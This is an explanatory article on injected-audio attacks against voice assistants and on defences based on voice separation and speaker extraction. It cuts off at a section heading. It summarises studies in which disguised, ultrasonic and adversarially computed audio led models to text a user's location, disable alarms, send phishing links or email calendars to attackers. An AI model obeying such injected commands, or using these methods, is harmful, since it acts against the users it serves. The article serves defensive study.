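# Defending voice assistants against injected audio when several people are speaking

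## What is injected audio?

Injected audio is sound that someone other than the user puts into a voice assistant's input to make the assistant follow instructions in it. The sound may reach the assistant through the air while the user is talking, or in a recording that the user gives it. Voice assistants are programs that people operate by speaking, such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri or the voice mode of ChatGPT. More than 350 million customers used Alexa in the past twelve months (Observer, *Andy Jassy Needs Alexa to Close the Sale*, 2026), and more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through voice or dictation (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-Live*, 2026).

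Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, staged an attack of this sort on the Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone whose assistant can operate other apps. The user asked for the weather in the city and a travel route. At the same time, a second, barely perceptible sound carried a command to share the phone's live location and text the link to the attacker. The assistant opened the map app, joined a location-sharing session and sent the link. The attacker had no access to the phone or its software and no control over what the user said. This is one demonstration on one device, and the account is slightly inconsistent (the office is noisy in the text but quiet in the figure), but it includes everything a defence has to deal with: a real user, a real request, and a second source of sound that the assistant treated as part of the same conversation.

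### From sound to action

In the older design, an assistant waits for a wake word and then turns speech into text. Amazon's *What is the Alexa Skills Kit?* describes the sequence for Alexa. When the user says "Alexa", the device streams the speech to Amazon's servers, software there recognises the words and works out what the user wants, and the service sends a request to a "skill" (a small voice app) that can fulfil it. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the recognition step in more detail. The microphone's voltage becomes a string of numbers, software cuts the string into short overlapping frames and computes features for each frame, and a recogniser finds the words that best fit the features. After that, the assistant works with the text, which carries no trace of the voice.

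Apple has published a fuller account of what happens before Siri answers. A small neural network runs all the time on a low-power processor and discards audio that does not seem to contain the trigger phrase. A larger model then checks the rest. On personal devices such as the iPhone, another component compares the voice with phrases the owner recorded during set-up (enrolment). Finally, software checks the whole utterance and cancels the request if it sounds like people talking to each other. One clue is the number of plausible transcriptions, since background noise and stray speech tend to produce several.

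Apple designed these checks to prevent accidents, and most of them apply at the start of an exchange. In Liu and colleagues' demonstration, the user had already started talking to the phone, so the attacker did not need a wake word. Apple repeats the voice comparison on the full request, but a sound that overlaps the owner's speech is mixed with a voice that should pass.

The newer design replaces the recogniser with an audio-language model, a language model that takes sound directly as input. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of feeding in the sound. Some models convert it into discrete tokens, units from a fixed list that the language model handles like pieces of text. Others pass acoustic features through a small adapter network, which maps them into the numerical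 space where the model represents text. Hybrid models do both. In each case the language model receives sound and text as one combined input, and it answers with text, speech or, in some commercial products, a tool call. A tool call is a structured request to other software, such as a request to look up a city's weather or send an email.

OpenAI's original ChatGPT Voice chained three models to transcribe speech, compose a reply and speak it. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, used a single model but waited for silence before responding. GPT-Live, released in July 2026, listens while it speaks and chooses many times a second whether to talk, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It hands harder work to a text model in the background, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* names GPT-6 Astra as one that developers can use. Amazon has moved Alexa in a similar direction. Engadget's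 *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* reports that Alexa+, launched in 2025, runs on large language models and that Amazon claims it can coordinate tens of thousands of services and devices.

The chain of separate models is still used alongside the newer products. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, recommends it to anyone who wants to inspect the text between stages, for instance to run policy checks before the assistant responds. A transcript is a natural place to look for an injected command, but a model that goes straight from sound to tool call need not produce one.

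The newer design also blurs the distinction between data and instructions, which the older one kept fairly clear. When a user asks an assistant to summarise a recorded meeting, the recording is data and the spoken request is an instruction. Chen and colleagues point out that audio can serve as both at once, so a sentence inside the recording may steer the assistant. The routes they list for such audio are clips that users upload, online meetings where each participant contributes a stream, and software agents that fetch audio from web pages or messages on their own.

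### Why the signal carries no names

When two sounds reach one microphone, their pressure waves add, and the microphone records the sum. The result is a mixture:

y(t) = x_user(t) + x_other(t)

Here y(t) is the recorded signal at time t, x_user(t) is the part from the user's voice, and x_other(t) is the part from everything else. Liu and colleagues use the same equation, but their second term is only the attacker's signal. The wider definition suits a defence better because x_other(t) might include an attacker, a colleague on the phone, a television, or all of them together.

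The microphone records one number at each instant. If the user's voice contributes 0.3 and the other sound −0.1, the recorded value is 0.2. It would also be 0.2 if the contributions were 0.5 and −0.3, or zero and 0.2, so a single value can't be used to determine how much each source contributed. Software can only estimate the contributions from patterns over time, such as the pitch of a voice or the way one syllable leads into the next.

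A chat program can store what the user typed separately from what it fetched from a web page, because the two arrive separately. Sound from a shared room arrives already mixed. A doctored recording is no easier to separate, since the mixing happened before the user opened the file. Liu and colleagues sensibly treat the user's voice as the only trusted source and the surroundings as untrusted, but the mixed signal y(t) has no labels showing which parts came from the user.

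An audio-language model may still learn to favour the main speaker. OpenAI says that GPT-Live is better than its predecessor at focusing on the user's voice amid traffic or nearby conversations, but a deliberate attack is harder to resist than such distractions. OpenAI's safety document for the release, the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), lists speaker identification and audio-specific perturbations among the topics that testers probed, but it reports no test in which a third party injects commands while the user is talking.

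### Four kinds of injected audio

A detector can only work with what an attack leaves in the signal, so it makes sense to sort injected audio by its traces.

The simplest kind of injected audio is a command in a voice other than the user's, either spoken by someone nearby or played through a loudspeaker. The mixture then contains a second voice and, usually, recognisable words. Attackers can disguise the speech so that people nearby don't notice or understand it. Liu and colleagues tried fast speech, dialect, foreign languages, whispering and several distortions that make a sentence resemble background noise. These disguises are meant to fool human listeners, but they can also reduce the evidence available for detection, since a whisper carries less vocal information to compare.

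An attacker can replay a recording of the user's voice or imitate it with speech synthesis. Comparing voices then helps the attacker, because the injected voice matches the user's or nearly does. The assistant has to rely on evidence that the sound came from a device instead of a mouth, or that the words make no sense as a request from the user.

Ultrasonic commands exploit a flaw in microphones. The attacker shifts speech above the range of human hearing, which ends at about 20 kHz, and the microphone's imperfect response shifts it back down to frequencies that the assistant processes. The standard example is DolphinAttack, from 2017. People in the room hear little or nothing, and the command exists as ordinary speech only in the recorded signal, so x_other(t) in the equation has to mean the sound's contribution after the microphone has converted it. To detect the attack, a defender can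 look for physical by-products of that conversion.

Adversarial perturbations do not require a second speaker. They are changes to an ordinary sound, computed against a model so that it responds as the attacker wants while people notice little or nothing. Any trace they leave is statistical and faint. Chen and colleagues shaped theirs to resemble the natural echo of a room. To compute them, they needed the model's architecture and parameters, which many developers publish, whereas the attacker in Liu and colleagues' study needed no inside knowledge of the assistant. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, also separates perturbations of this kind from attacks that spoof or jam a sensor.

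An attacker can combine these kinds, for example by sending a cloned voice over ultrasound. Test results for one kind of attack don't necessarily apply to another. The ten attack methods in Liu and colleagues' benchmark all use either disguised speech or inaudible high-frequency sound. Their defence, CADV (Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification), has therefore been tested against two of the four kinds, and they expect it to be less reliable against replay and good voice cloning.

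### Attackers and bystanders

Most second voices are harmless. A bystander is anyone other than the user who happens to be talking, and an assistant in a kitchen or an open-plan office picks up bystanders all day. They can activate it unintentionally. Apple lists three sources of unintended activation: the owner says something that resembles the trigger phrase, another person says the phrase, or another person says something close to it, such as "cereal". In their 2023 survey, Li, Chen and colleagues mention Siri activating in response to "Are you serious?" and starting to transcribe.

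An attacker differs from a bystander in purpose, which can't be detected from the waveform. For example, a colleague at the next desk might say "send me the link" to somebody else while the user is dictating. The microphone then picks up a second voice speaking a valid command, just as it would in an attack. If the colleague says it to the phone as a prank, the same words in the same voice become injected audio. A defence that blocked every second voice would stop the prank and most other attacks with audible speech, but it would also stop the assistant from working when other people are talking nearby. Liu and colleagues encountered this problem with CADV, which could misclassify sustained talk by other people as an injected command.

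In a jailbreak, the user has full control over the input and tries to get round the assistant's safety rules. This differs from injected audio, where the defence is meant to protect the user's wishes.

### Counting the errors

A detector usually scores each input, giving higher scores to those that look more like an attack, and flags any input that scores above a chosen threshold. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of injected commands that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. The counts below come from an invented test with 200 injected commands and 1,000 harmless inputs.

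| Threshold | Injected, flagged | Injected, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 196 | 4 | 120 | 880 | 98% | 12% |
| Middle | 190 | 10 | 50 | 950 | 95% | 5% |
| High | 160 | 40 | 10 | 990 | 80% | 1% |

With a higher threshold, the detector flags fewer harmless inputs but misses more attacks. At the middle setting, it misses 5% of the attacks and flags 5% of the harmless inputs. The rate at which these two errors are equal is called the equal error rate, here 5%. It is useful for comparing detectors because it summarizes each one in a single number, but a detector can be run at a different threshold. For an assistant that people use dozens of times a day, wrongly blocking one harmless request in twenty would probably be intolerable, so the designer would choose a higher threshold and accept more missed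 attacks.

Each rate has its own denominator, so neither gives the share of alarms that are real. At the middle setting, 190 of 240 alarms were real, but only because the test contained one attack for every five harmless inputs. With one attack per 10,000 harmless inputs, the same detector would raise about 500 false alarms for each attack it caught.

Papers on speaker verification, the task of confirming that a voice belongs to a particular person, use the opposite convention, in which accepting the user is the successful outcome. Apple's *Personalized Hey Siri* (2018) uses "false reject" for cases where the owner says the phrase and the device does not wake, and "imposter accept" for cases where somebody else's voice is accepted. In the terms used for injected audio, a false reject is a false positive, because the system has rejected a harmless input, and an imposter accept is a missed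 attack. Raising the threshold also has the opposite effect. A speaker-verification score measures resemblance to the user, so a higher threshold rejects more people, including the user, whereas a higher threshold on a suspicion score lets more inputs through. Wake-word research uses another measure. Apple reports a detector's false activations per hour or per month of listening, which can't be converted into a share of inputs without knowing how many inputs there were.

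Detection rate also differs from attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the assistant does what the attacker wanted. An attack that the detector misses may still fail because the assistant could not make out the command or followed the user instead. Many papers shorten attack success rate to ASR, which also stands for automatic speech recognition in this literature.

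## How often do injected commands work?

Researchers have measured attack success rates from 0% to 100%, depending on how the command is disguised, which model is attacked and how the sound reaches it. They staged every attack themselves, so these rates don't show how often people attempt such attacks outside experiments.

The test closest to everyday use is AudioAgentSecurity, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues released in July 2026 with their phone demonstration. It has 200 pairs of instructions, each with an ordinary request and a harmful one, in eight areas including smart homes, banking and navigation. In one pair, the user wants the air conditioning turned up and the attacker wants the burglar alarm off. A speech synthesiser read out all the instructions. The researchers then disguised the harmful ones in ten ways and laid them over the user's speech, producing 2,160 attack samples.

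Eleven models received these samples in a closed test environment with more than 50 simulated tools. The software logged every tool call, and another language model, Qwen-Max, helped judge whether each response served the user or the attacker.

On average, the attacker's command succeeded in 49.37% of runs. Averages for individual models ranged from 26.95% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 69.10% for a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Success rates varied even more by disguise than by model.

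| Disguise | Attacker's command followed | User's request completed |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 75.95% |
| Ultrasonic (DolphinAttack) | 81.55% | 11.55% |
| Pulsed sound | 75.50% | 18.32% |
| Foreign language | 72.36% | 17.14% |
| High frequency | 70.55% | 34.27% |
| Dialect | 56.18% | 27.77% |
| Noise-like texture | 48.95% | 18.14% |
| Altered speed | 42.32% | 27.14% |
| Scrambled spectrum | 32.95% | 33.09% |
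| Inverted spectrum | 7.59% | 42.23% |
| Whisper | 5.77% | 22.55% |
| Average under attack | 49.37% | 25.22% |

The right-hand column shows that injected audio also keeps the models from completing users' requests. They completed about three quarters of requests without an attack, but only a quarter with injected audio. Whispered commands had this effect even though the models rarely obeyed them. The models followed the attacker in about 6% of those runs and the user in about 23%, so they did neither in more than 70%.

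Sometimes a model carried out both the attacker's command and the user's request. With ultrasonic commands, Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker in 92% of runs and completed the user's request in 22.5%, so at least 14.5% of runs must have counted as both. Such runs don't fit the researchers' definition of a successful attack, in which the model carries out the attacker's command instead of the user's. Doing both is arguably the worst outcome for the user, who gets the right answer and has no reason to suspect an attack.

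The attacker did not need precise timing. The attack's success rate stayed level or rose as the injected speech overlapped more of the user's speech, while the share of completed requests often fell below 20% once the overlap passed three quarters. Wording mattered more than timing, with average success ranging from 19.72% to 60.79% depending on which of six phrases opened the command. Each phrase was meant to make the command sound like a new instruction.

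### Why the weakest model looked safest

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest attack success rate, but it was also the worst at completing users' requests, finishing only 42% without an attack and 10.10% under attack. A model that often fails to carry out clear requests will also fail to carry out disguised ones. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest attack success rate, but it completed 93% of requests without an attack and 41% under attack, the highest share of any model in that condition.

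Liu and colleagues call this a capability paradox and suggest that better hearing makes a model more sensitive to disguised commands. Their averages for the eleven models support a link, with a correlation of about 0.79 between normal completion rate and attack success rate.

Dividing each model's attack success rate by its normal completion rate crudely corrects for competence. Flash-Lite then drops from first place to fifth, with a ratio of 0.64. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-Flash has the lowest ratio, 0.48. It completed 93.5% of requests when there was no attack, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro, but followed the attacker in only 45.10% of runs. A capable model therefore doesn't have to be an easy target, although the benchmark results don't show why the models differ.

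Gemini 3 Pro may also have been at a disadvantage. The researchers used it to expand their first set of instructions into a larger one, and a model may follow commands more readily when it helped write them.

### From sound files to rooms

Tests that mix two sound files in software leave out the effects of the room, the loudspeaker and the microphone. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of direction by placing the source of the attack half a metre from a device and moving it around the device in steps of 15 degrees, repeating each configuration 20 times. The mean success rate fell from 69% head-on to 28% at 90 degrees, though some combinations of model and disguise still worked about half the time from the side.

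The head-on success rate is higher than the benchmark's average for the same ten disguises, even though a real room should make the attack harder. The physical test probably used a different set of models, so the decline with angle is more informative than the head-on rate.

Success also fell with distance, especially for inaudible commands. Commands in a foreign language worked from further away. The researchers tried them on three more models at two, three, four and five metres, and 10 of the 12 combinations succeeded. They reported only one outcome for each combination, so the results show that an attack from across a room is possible but don't give a reliable success rate.

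An attack is less dangerous if people nearby can hear and understand it, because the user can intervene. Twenty volunteers from the researchers' laboratory therefore talked to the Doubao phone without knowing when an injection would come or what form it would take. All were aged 20 to 40 and had passed a hearing test. Each completed ten trials with each of three families of disguise, giving 600 judgements in total.

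Inaudible commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. Distorted commands, such as pulsed sound, were also effective, but volunteers often noticed something strange. When commands were disguised with dialect or similar methods, many volunteers heard a voice but didn't understand the command. The volunteers were young adults with good hearing, who are more likely than older people to detect very high frequencies, so in that respect the test was fairly hard for the attacker. But they all made the same request to the same phone, and they worked in a laboratory that studies these attacks, so they may listen differently from other users.

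### What the benchmark leaves open

Ultrasonic commands had the highest success rate in the benchmark, but that figure is the hardest to interpret because these commands need a microphone to turn them into ordinary speech, and a model that receives a sound file has no microphone. Many speech models also use audio sampled 16,000 times a second, which can't represent frequencies above 8,000 Hz, so an ultrasonic signal would be lost.

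Liu and colleagues don't clearly explain how the command survived. They may have simulated the microphone in software. If so, the models perhaps received something close to plain speech, which would make a high success rate unsurprising. The phone trials don't have this problem because they used real sound and a real microphone.

*Sirens' Whisper* provides separate evidence that inaudible speech can reach a model through a real microphone. Ling, Hu and colleagues sent long, structured prompts to speech-driven models at frequencies near the upper limit of hearing, using ordinary consumer hardware and no inside knowledge of the models. Listeners could not distinguish the sound from background audio alone.

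The prompts were jailbreaks, so the researchers measured whether a model gave a forbidden answer. Commercial models did not refuse up to 94% of the time, and gave specific and convincing answers up to 92.5% of the time. Ling and colleagues argue that the same channel could carry injected commands. This is plausible because the channel can carry any speech, but a model that answers a forbidden question won't necessarily be tricked into sending a message or changing a setting.

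The sandbox is another weak point of AudioAgentSecurity. It included a tool for corrupting all of a user's media files, which a real phone assistant is unlikely to have, and a real banking app might ask for a fingerprint before changing a transfer limit. Liu and colleagues warn that their logs don't prove that a deployed assistant would take the same action. But they also call their results "realistic lower bounds", which seems too strong for simulated tools and audio mixed in software.

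They also acknowledge that a language model acting as judge can introduce bias. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2025), a test of five models, gives some idea of how much. Two volunteers checked 100 of the judge's verdicts for each task. For injected instructions, they agreed with 84% to 88% of the verdicts, depending on the model under test. If Qwen-Max makes errors at a similar rate, small differences between models in the benchmark mean little, but the gap between whispers and foreign speech is far too large to be explained by the judging.

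### Attacks computed against a model

Adversarial perturbations succeed more often than disguised speech, partly because the attacker tailors them to a particular model. Chen and colleagues tested their version, AudioHijack, on 13 models. For each model, they prepared the audio using 100 sample user requests, then tested it with 100 new ones. Testing with new requests matters because an attacker who doctors a recording can't know what the user will ask about it.

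The first set of tests covered 13,000 attempts to make models misbehave, such as by refusing a request, passing on false information or giving the user a phishing link. Average success, as judged by three language models, ranged from 84% to 94% depending on the type of misbehaviour. The second set used three models that could call tools. Average success ranged from 79% to 96%, the range the researchers quote for the whole study.

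These figures are averages, and the results varied between models. SpeechGPT, an older model, misbehaved in only 15% to 42% of attempts. It represents sound with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, whereas two similar models use more than 16,300. The researchers think the smaller vocabulary gives an attacker fewer ways to steer the model.

The 79% came from the only two-step task, in which the model had to look up the user's calendar and then email its contents to the attacker. Voxtral-Mini, a small model from Mistral AI, did this in 59% of attempts. It often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

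Longer recordings were also harder to attack. When Chen and colleagues confined the perturbation to one short segment, the attack's success rate against a small Google model fell from 97% for a one-minute clip to 58% for a ten-minute clip. Doubling the segment's length raised the rate to 89%, so an attacker who can alter more of a long meeting recording can succeed almost as often as on a short one.

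The main limitation is that the attacker needs the model's parameters, or weights. Commercial services usually keep these secret, but a developer may publish the weights of a closely related model. Chen and colleagues computed perturbations on published models and sent them to three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI.

Two of the agents were closely related to the published models, and attacks on them succeeded 52% to 98% of the time, depending on the misbehaviour. The third shared its audio component with a published model but used a different, larger language model, and attacks on it succeeded 14% to 65% of the time. Attempts to trigger unauthorised tool calls succeeded 58% and 65% of the time against the first two agents and 41% against the third.

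The researchers sent the services only samples that had already worked on the published model, 50 for each type of misbehaviour. The figures are therefore success rates for preselected audio, though an attacker would probably select samples the same way. The researchers also sent the audio directly as data, without playing it in a room or testing a phone or smart speaker.

Echoes, background noise and the microphone alter a perturbation played aloud. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, measured the effect on one model, Qwen2-Audio, with full access to its weights. Their perturbations worked every time as sound files. Success fell to zero when they played the same kind of perturbation from a laptop and recorded it on a phone, but returned to 100% when they prepared the perturbations to withstand these changes.

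The 100% success rate is less alarming than it looks because each rate came from ten responses by the model, nobody was speaking at the same time, and the model had no tools. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the attacker's chosen words appeared in the model's output. Changing the recording's sampling rate by a fifth reduced success from 100% to zero. Sadasivan and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew about the sampling change could prepare for it, as the researchers themselves had already done for other changes. Telling the model to ignore background noise made no difference.

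A separate experiment tested noise designed only to confuse the model, played together with recorded speech. The noise disrupted transcription much more than random noise of similar loudness did. Like the whispers in AudioAgentSecurity, this kind of sound can make an assistant useless without giving an attacker control of it.

### The same model, opposite results

A model can resist one attack and fail against another. Hou and colleagues tested five models with several kinds of injected audio, including misleading background sounds and biased spoken remarks. In the test most relevant to commands, the user typed a question about a recording to which an attacker had added a different, spoken question. The attack succeeded if the model answered the spoken question.

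GPT-4o-audio, a preview model from OpenAI, did so 97% of the time. The figure was 90% for Qwen2-Audio and 52% for SALMONN, a research model. For two others it was very low: 8% for Alibaba's Qwen-Omni-Turbo and 6% for Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. (The researchers report the share of attacks that failed; these percentages are the remainder.)

AudioAgentSecurity found the reverse order for the two commercial models, with Qwen-Omni-Turbo following the attacker in 56.40% of runs and GPT-4o-audio in 49.60%. In Chen and colleagues' study, Phi-4-Multimodal misused tools in 78% to 92% of attempts.

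One likely reason is that the user's request reached the model differently in the two tests. In Hou and colleagues' test it arrived as text, so a model could in principle treat everything in the recording as data. In AudioAgentSecurity, the user's request and the attacker's command were both spoken and mixed into a single recording. This difference would explain Qwen-Omni-Turbo's worse result, but not GPT-4o-audio's better one. Ignoring spoken questions doesn't protect Phi-4-Multimodal from Chen and colleagues' attack, because they computed their perturbations using the model's own weights.

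The stakes also differed. Answering the wrong question about a scientific abstract does no harm, so a model with safety training might answer it but refuse to disable an alarm. Hou and colleagues found that models with better safety scores resisted injected audio more often, while models that were better at following instructions resisted it less. With only five models, these trends could easily be due to chance. The researchers therefore trained some of the open models further to strengthen each ability, and they report that resistance changed as they expected.

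The researchers also added a defensive instruction to each model's system prompt. Attack success fell from 90% to 68% for Qwen2-Audio and from 52% to 25% for SALMONN, but only from 97% to 95% for GPT-4o-audio, the most vulnerable model.

### Older models and current products

Many of these models have successors. Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 models and their successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which is the newest Google model in their benchmark, but Google has released newer models since. The benchmark also includes Qwen3-Omni, the successor to Qwen2.5-Omni. OpenAI has launched GPT-Live since it released the GPT-4o audio preview, but Liu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Hou and colleagues did not test it.

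The benchmark includes an older and a newer model from each of two families. Average attack success rose from 59.70% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69.10% for Gemini 3 Pro. It fell from 55.55% for Qwen2.5-Omni to 45.10% for Qwen3-Omni-Flash, even though the newer Qwen model completed more requests when there was no attack. An older model's results are therefore a poor basis for predicting how its successor will respond.

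## Can an assistant separate overlapping voices?

Software can separate two overlapping voices very well when researchers make the mixture by adding clean recordings together. It does much worse in real rooms, where its mistakes can hide an injected command or make a harmless request look like an attack.

Source separation splits a mixture into estimated tracks, ideally one for each sound source. A defence needs it because later checks work best on one voice at a time. A transcript of two people talking at once is jumbled, and a voice check on the mixture would compare the user's voice with a blend of two voices. Separation alone can't show which track is the user's.

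### From one mixture to two tracks

Most separators follow the same steps, according to the survey *Advances in Speech Separation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). An encoder converts the mixture into a grid of numbers, a separator estimates how much of each number belongs to each voice, and a decoder converts the results back into sound. *MossFormer2* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes an Alibaba model of this type, which CADV uses for its separation check.

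MossFormer2's encoder moves along the waveform 8 samples at a time and turns each stretch of 16 samples into 512 numbers. At 8,000 samples a second, the rate in the researchers' tests, each stretch lasts 2 milliseconds and one second of sound contains 999 overlapping stretches. Each of the 512 numbers measures how strongly the stretch matches a short waveform pattern learned in training.

The separator then computes a mask for each voice. A mask is another grid of the same size, and the software multiplies it with the encoder's grid number by number. If the encoder's grid has 0.8 at some point, and the two voices' masks have 0.75 and 0.25 there, the voices receive 0.6 and 0.2. The network chooses the mask values by relating distant parts of the recording to each other and following finer repeating patterns in the speech. Finally, the decoder turns each masked grid into a waveform.

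Masks are not essential. Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *TF-MossFormer*, present a later Alibaba model that predicts the spectrum of each voice directly.

MossFormer2 takes about 0.05 seconds to separate one second of sound on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre processor. The bigger obstacle to live use is that the network uses the whole recording, including sound that comes after the moment it is separating. A defence must either wait for the user to finish or separate the sound in chunks, which gives the network less context.

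### Training without a fixed order

Researchers train a separator on mixtures they make themselves, so they know the true tracks. But they can't always compare the first output with speaker A's track, because nothing in the mixture makes A the first speaker. A model that separated both voices perfectly but returned them in the opposite order would get a terrible score.

Permutation-invariant training solves this by trying every pairing of outputs with true voices and keeping the best:

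loss = −max_π (1/C) Σ_i score(s_i, ŝ_π(i))

Here C is the number of voices, s_i is a true voice, ŝ is an estimated one and π is a pairing. Suppose the first output scores 2 against speaker A and 14 against speaker B, while the second scores 16 against A and 1 against B. Pairing the first output with A and the second with B gives an average of 1.5. The opposite pairing gives 15, so training uses 15. The number of possible pairings grows from 2 with two voices to 120 with five.

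As a result, the user might be on the first output track in one recording and on the second in the next, so a defence needs its own rule for finding the user. Liu and colleagues treat the dominant speech as the user's. This is reasonable when an attacker is trying to go unnoticed, but a command that reached the microphone louder than the user's voice would be labelled as the user's.

### Measuring the result

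The standard score is the scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio, or SI-SDR. Le Roux, Wisdom and colleagues (2018), in *SDR*, recommended it over an older measure that could give a high score to a badly damaged recording. The formula is:

SI-SDR = 10 log₁₀( ‖αs‖² / ‖αs − ŝ‖² ), with α = ŝᵀs / ‖s‖²

In this formula, s is the true voice and ŝ is the estimate. The double bars with a square stand for energy, the sum of the squared samples, and ŝᵀs is the sum of the products of matching samples. The factor α rescales the true voice to fit the estimate as closely as possible, and the remaining difference counts as error.

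For example, if the true voice in a two-sample recording is (2, −2) and the estimate is (1.1, −0.9), then α is 4/8, or 0.5. The rescaled voice is (1, −1), with an energy of 2, and the error has an energy of 0.02. The ratio is 100, which is 20 decibels (dB), since every 10 dB stands for a factor of ten. The estimate is only about half as loud as the true voice, but that doesn't lower its score.

Researchers usually report the improvement, which is the separated track's score minus the original mixture's score. A mixture of two equally loud voices scores about 0 dB, so after an improvement of 24 dB, the error in the separated track has about 0.4% of the voice's energy.

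The score does not show what this seemingly negligible error consists of. It might be a faint hiss throughout the recording or a few clear words. Suppose an injected command has a hundredth of the energy of the user's speech and the separator leaves all of it in the user's track. If nothing else is wrong, the track scores 20 dB and still contains the complete command. The improvement would be zero, which is one reason to check both the score and the improvement.

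Conversely, a short burst of distortion can lower the score sharply even if the speech remains easy to understand, because the score covers the whole recording at once, as *Voice Signal Processing for Machine Learning. The Case of Speaker Isolation* (2024) explains.

### From clean mixtures to meeting rooms

The best-known test, WSJ0-2mix, combines recordings of two people reading from the Wall Street Journal. The voices overlap completely, differ in loudness by no more than 5 dB and belong to people who are not in the training recordings. Zhao and colleagues tested MossFormer2 on this set and four others.

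| Test | Voices | Conditions | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSJ0-2mix | 2 | Clean | 24.1 dB |
| WSJ0-3mix | 3 | Clean | 22.2 dB |
| Libri2Mix | 2 | Clean | 21.7 dB |
| WHAM! | 2 | Noise | 18.1 dB |
| WHAMR! | 2 | Noise and echoes | 17.0 dB |

Progress on separating two voices in clean recordings has nearly stopped. The best system in Le Roux and colleagues' 2018 comparison achieved a 14.6 dB improvement on the WSJ0-2mix test. MossFormer2 reached 24.1 dB in 2023, and TF-MossFormer reached 24.4 dB in 2026. The test may be part of the reason, because its supposedly clean recordings contain some noise. *A Study of the Scale Invariant Signal to Distortion Ratio* (2025) shows that a separator would lose points for removing this noise perfectly.

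A third voice reduces separation quality more than the table shows. When three voices are equally loud, each has half the combined energy of the other two, so it starts at about −3 dB. An improvement of 22.2 dB brings each track to roughly 19 dB, about 5 dB below the result for two voices.

Some newer models estimate the number of voices themselves. The model in *REDnet* (2026) handles mixtures of two to five people and beats earlier systems at three, four and five. In one comparison, having to estimate the number of speakers lowered the improvement in separation only from 20.9 to 20.8 dB. However, these mixtures were made from read speech, with everyone talking at once. In a kitchen, people stop and start, so the number of voices can change within a single request.

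Echoes hinder separation more than the number of speakers does. *Moving Speaker Separation via Parallel Spectral-Spatial Processing* (2026) reports 11.4 dB on WHAMR! with one microphone, compared with 12.0 dB for a rival system. These are final scores, so they can't be compared directly with the improvements in the table. At 11.4 dB, the error has about 7% of the voice's energy. Some of that error is leftover echo and noise, which would matter less to a defence than another person's words.

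Researchers usually have no clean recording of each voice in a real conversation to compare with, so they count wrong words in the transcript instead. In *Mitigating Speaker Leakage in Cascaded Multi-talker ASR with Diarization-based Transcript Correction*, Yepdjio Nkouanga, Luo and colleagues (2026) separated pairs of voices with MossFormer2 and then transcribed each track. The word error rate was 3.5% for clean artificial mixtures and 9.3% for noisy ones. For real meetings, it was 24.0% with sound from the participants' headsets and 35.5% with a single distant microphone.

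Some of these errors come from the speech recogniser, which is also less accurate with distant voices. Even so, errors increased tenfold from clean mixtures to a meeting room, so scores on WSJ0-2mix are a poor guide to how well an assistant would separate voices at home. The researchers also kept only meeting segments with two speakers, which is the easiest case for a model with two outputs.

### Extracting only the user's voice

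An assistant that already has a recording of the user can try to isolate that voice from the others, a method called target-speaker extraction. The software converts the enrolment recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents the voice, and uses it to guide a network towards that person's speech. The network outputs a single track, so the assistant does not need to count the voices or work out which track is the user's. It could then act on that track and ignore all other audio.

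This approach requires users to enrol by recording a sample of their voice. In the *SLT 2026 REAL-TSE Challenge* (2026), a competition using real conversations, the enrolment clips averaged 9 to 11 seconds, depending on the data set. A personal phone can collect that much during set-up, but visitors who use a smart speaker won't have enrolled. Liu and colleagues designed CADV to work without enrolment for this reason.

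Extraction can also pick the wrong person. *An Investigation on Speaker Augmentation for End-to-End Speaker Extraction* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls this target confusion and attributes it largely to embeddings that don't distinguish voices well enough. During an attack, this mistake could be worse than having no defence, because the software would remove the user's voice and give the assistant a clean copy of the attacker's command.

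Extracting the wrong speaker is a common mistake in noise. In *Speaker-Consistent Grounding for Confusion-Resilient LLM-Based Target Speech Extraction* (2026), an extractor based on a language model returned the wrong speaker for 6.87% of clean test mixtures and 18.95% of noisy ones. Producing several candidate tracks and selecting one reduced these rates to 0.75% and 10.46%. Selection works only if at least one candidate contains the right person. In the noisy cases that the researchers examined in detail, no candidate did for a third of the original mistakes.

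Klement, Masuyama and colleagues (2026) point out in *Technical Report for MERL's Real-TSE Challenge Submission* that extractors improve simulated mixtures by more than 20 dB but often fail on distant recordings of real conversations. Their system won one of the competition's two tracks. After training on simulated, fully overlapping speech, it got 53% of the words or other text units wrong on the development recordings. Adding simulated conversations and then real recordings to the training data reduced this to 37%.

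Klement and colleagues also had to train the model to output silence when the enrolled person was absent. In one training stage, 5% of the examples paired a mixture with someone who was not in it and used silence as the correct output. Even then, pushing the model too hard to match the enrolled voice made it produce sounds resembling that person when only noise was present. An assistant that trusted the extracted track could mistake these sounds for the user.

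Extraction offers little protection against replayed or imitated speech, because that speech also matches the user's enrolled voice. It can also miss the real user when they speak differently from how they did at enrolment. One benchmark in the survey *Multimodal Target Speaker Extraction* (2026) tests this with people who enrol in a normal voice and later whisper, or the other way round.

### Separating by direction

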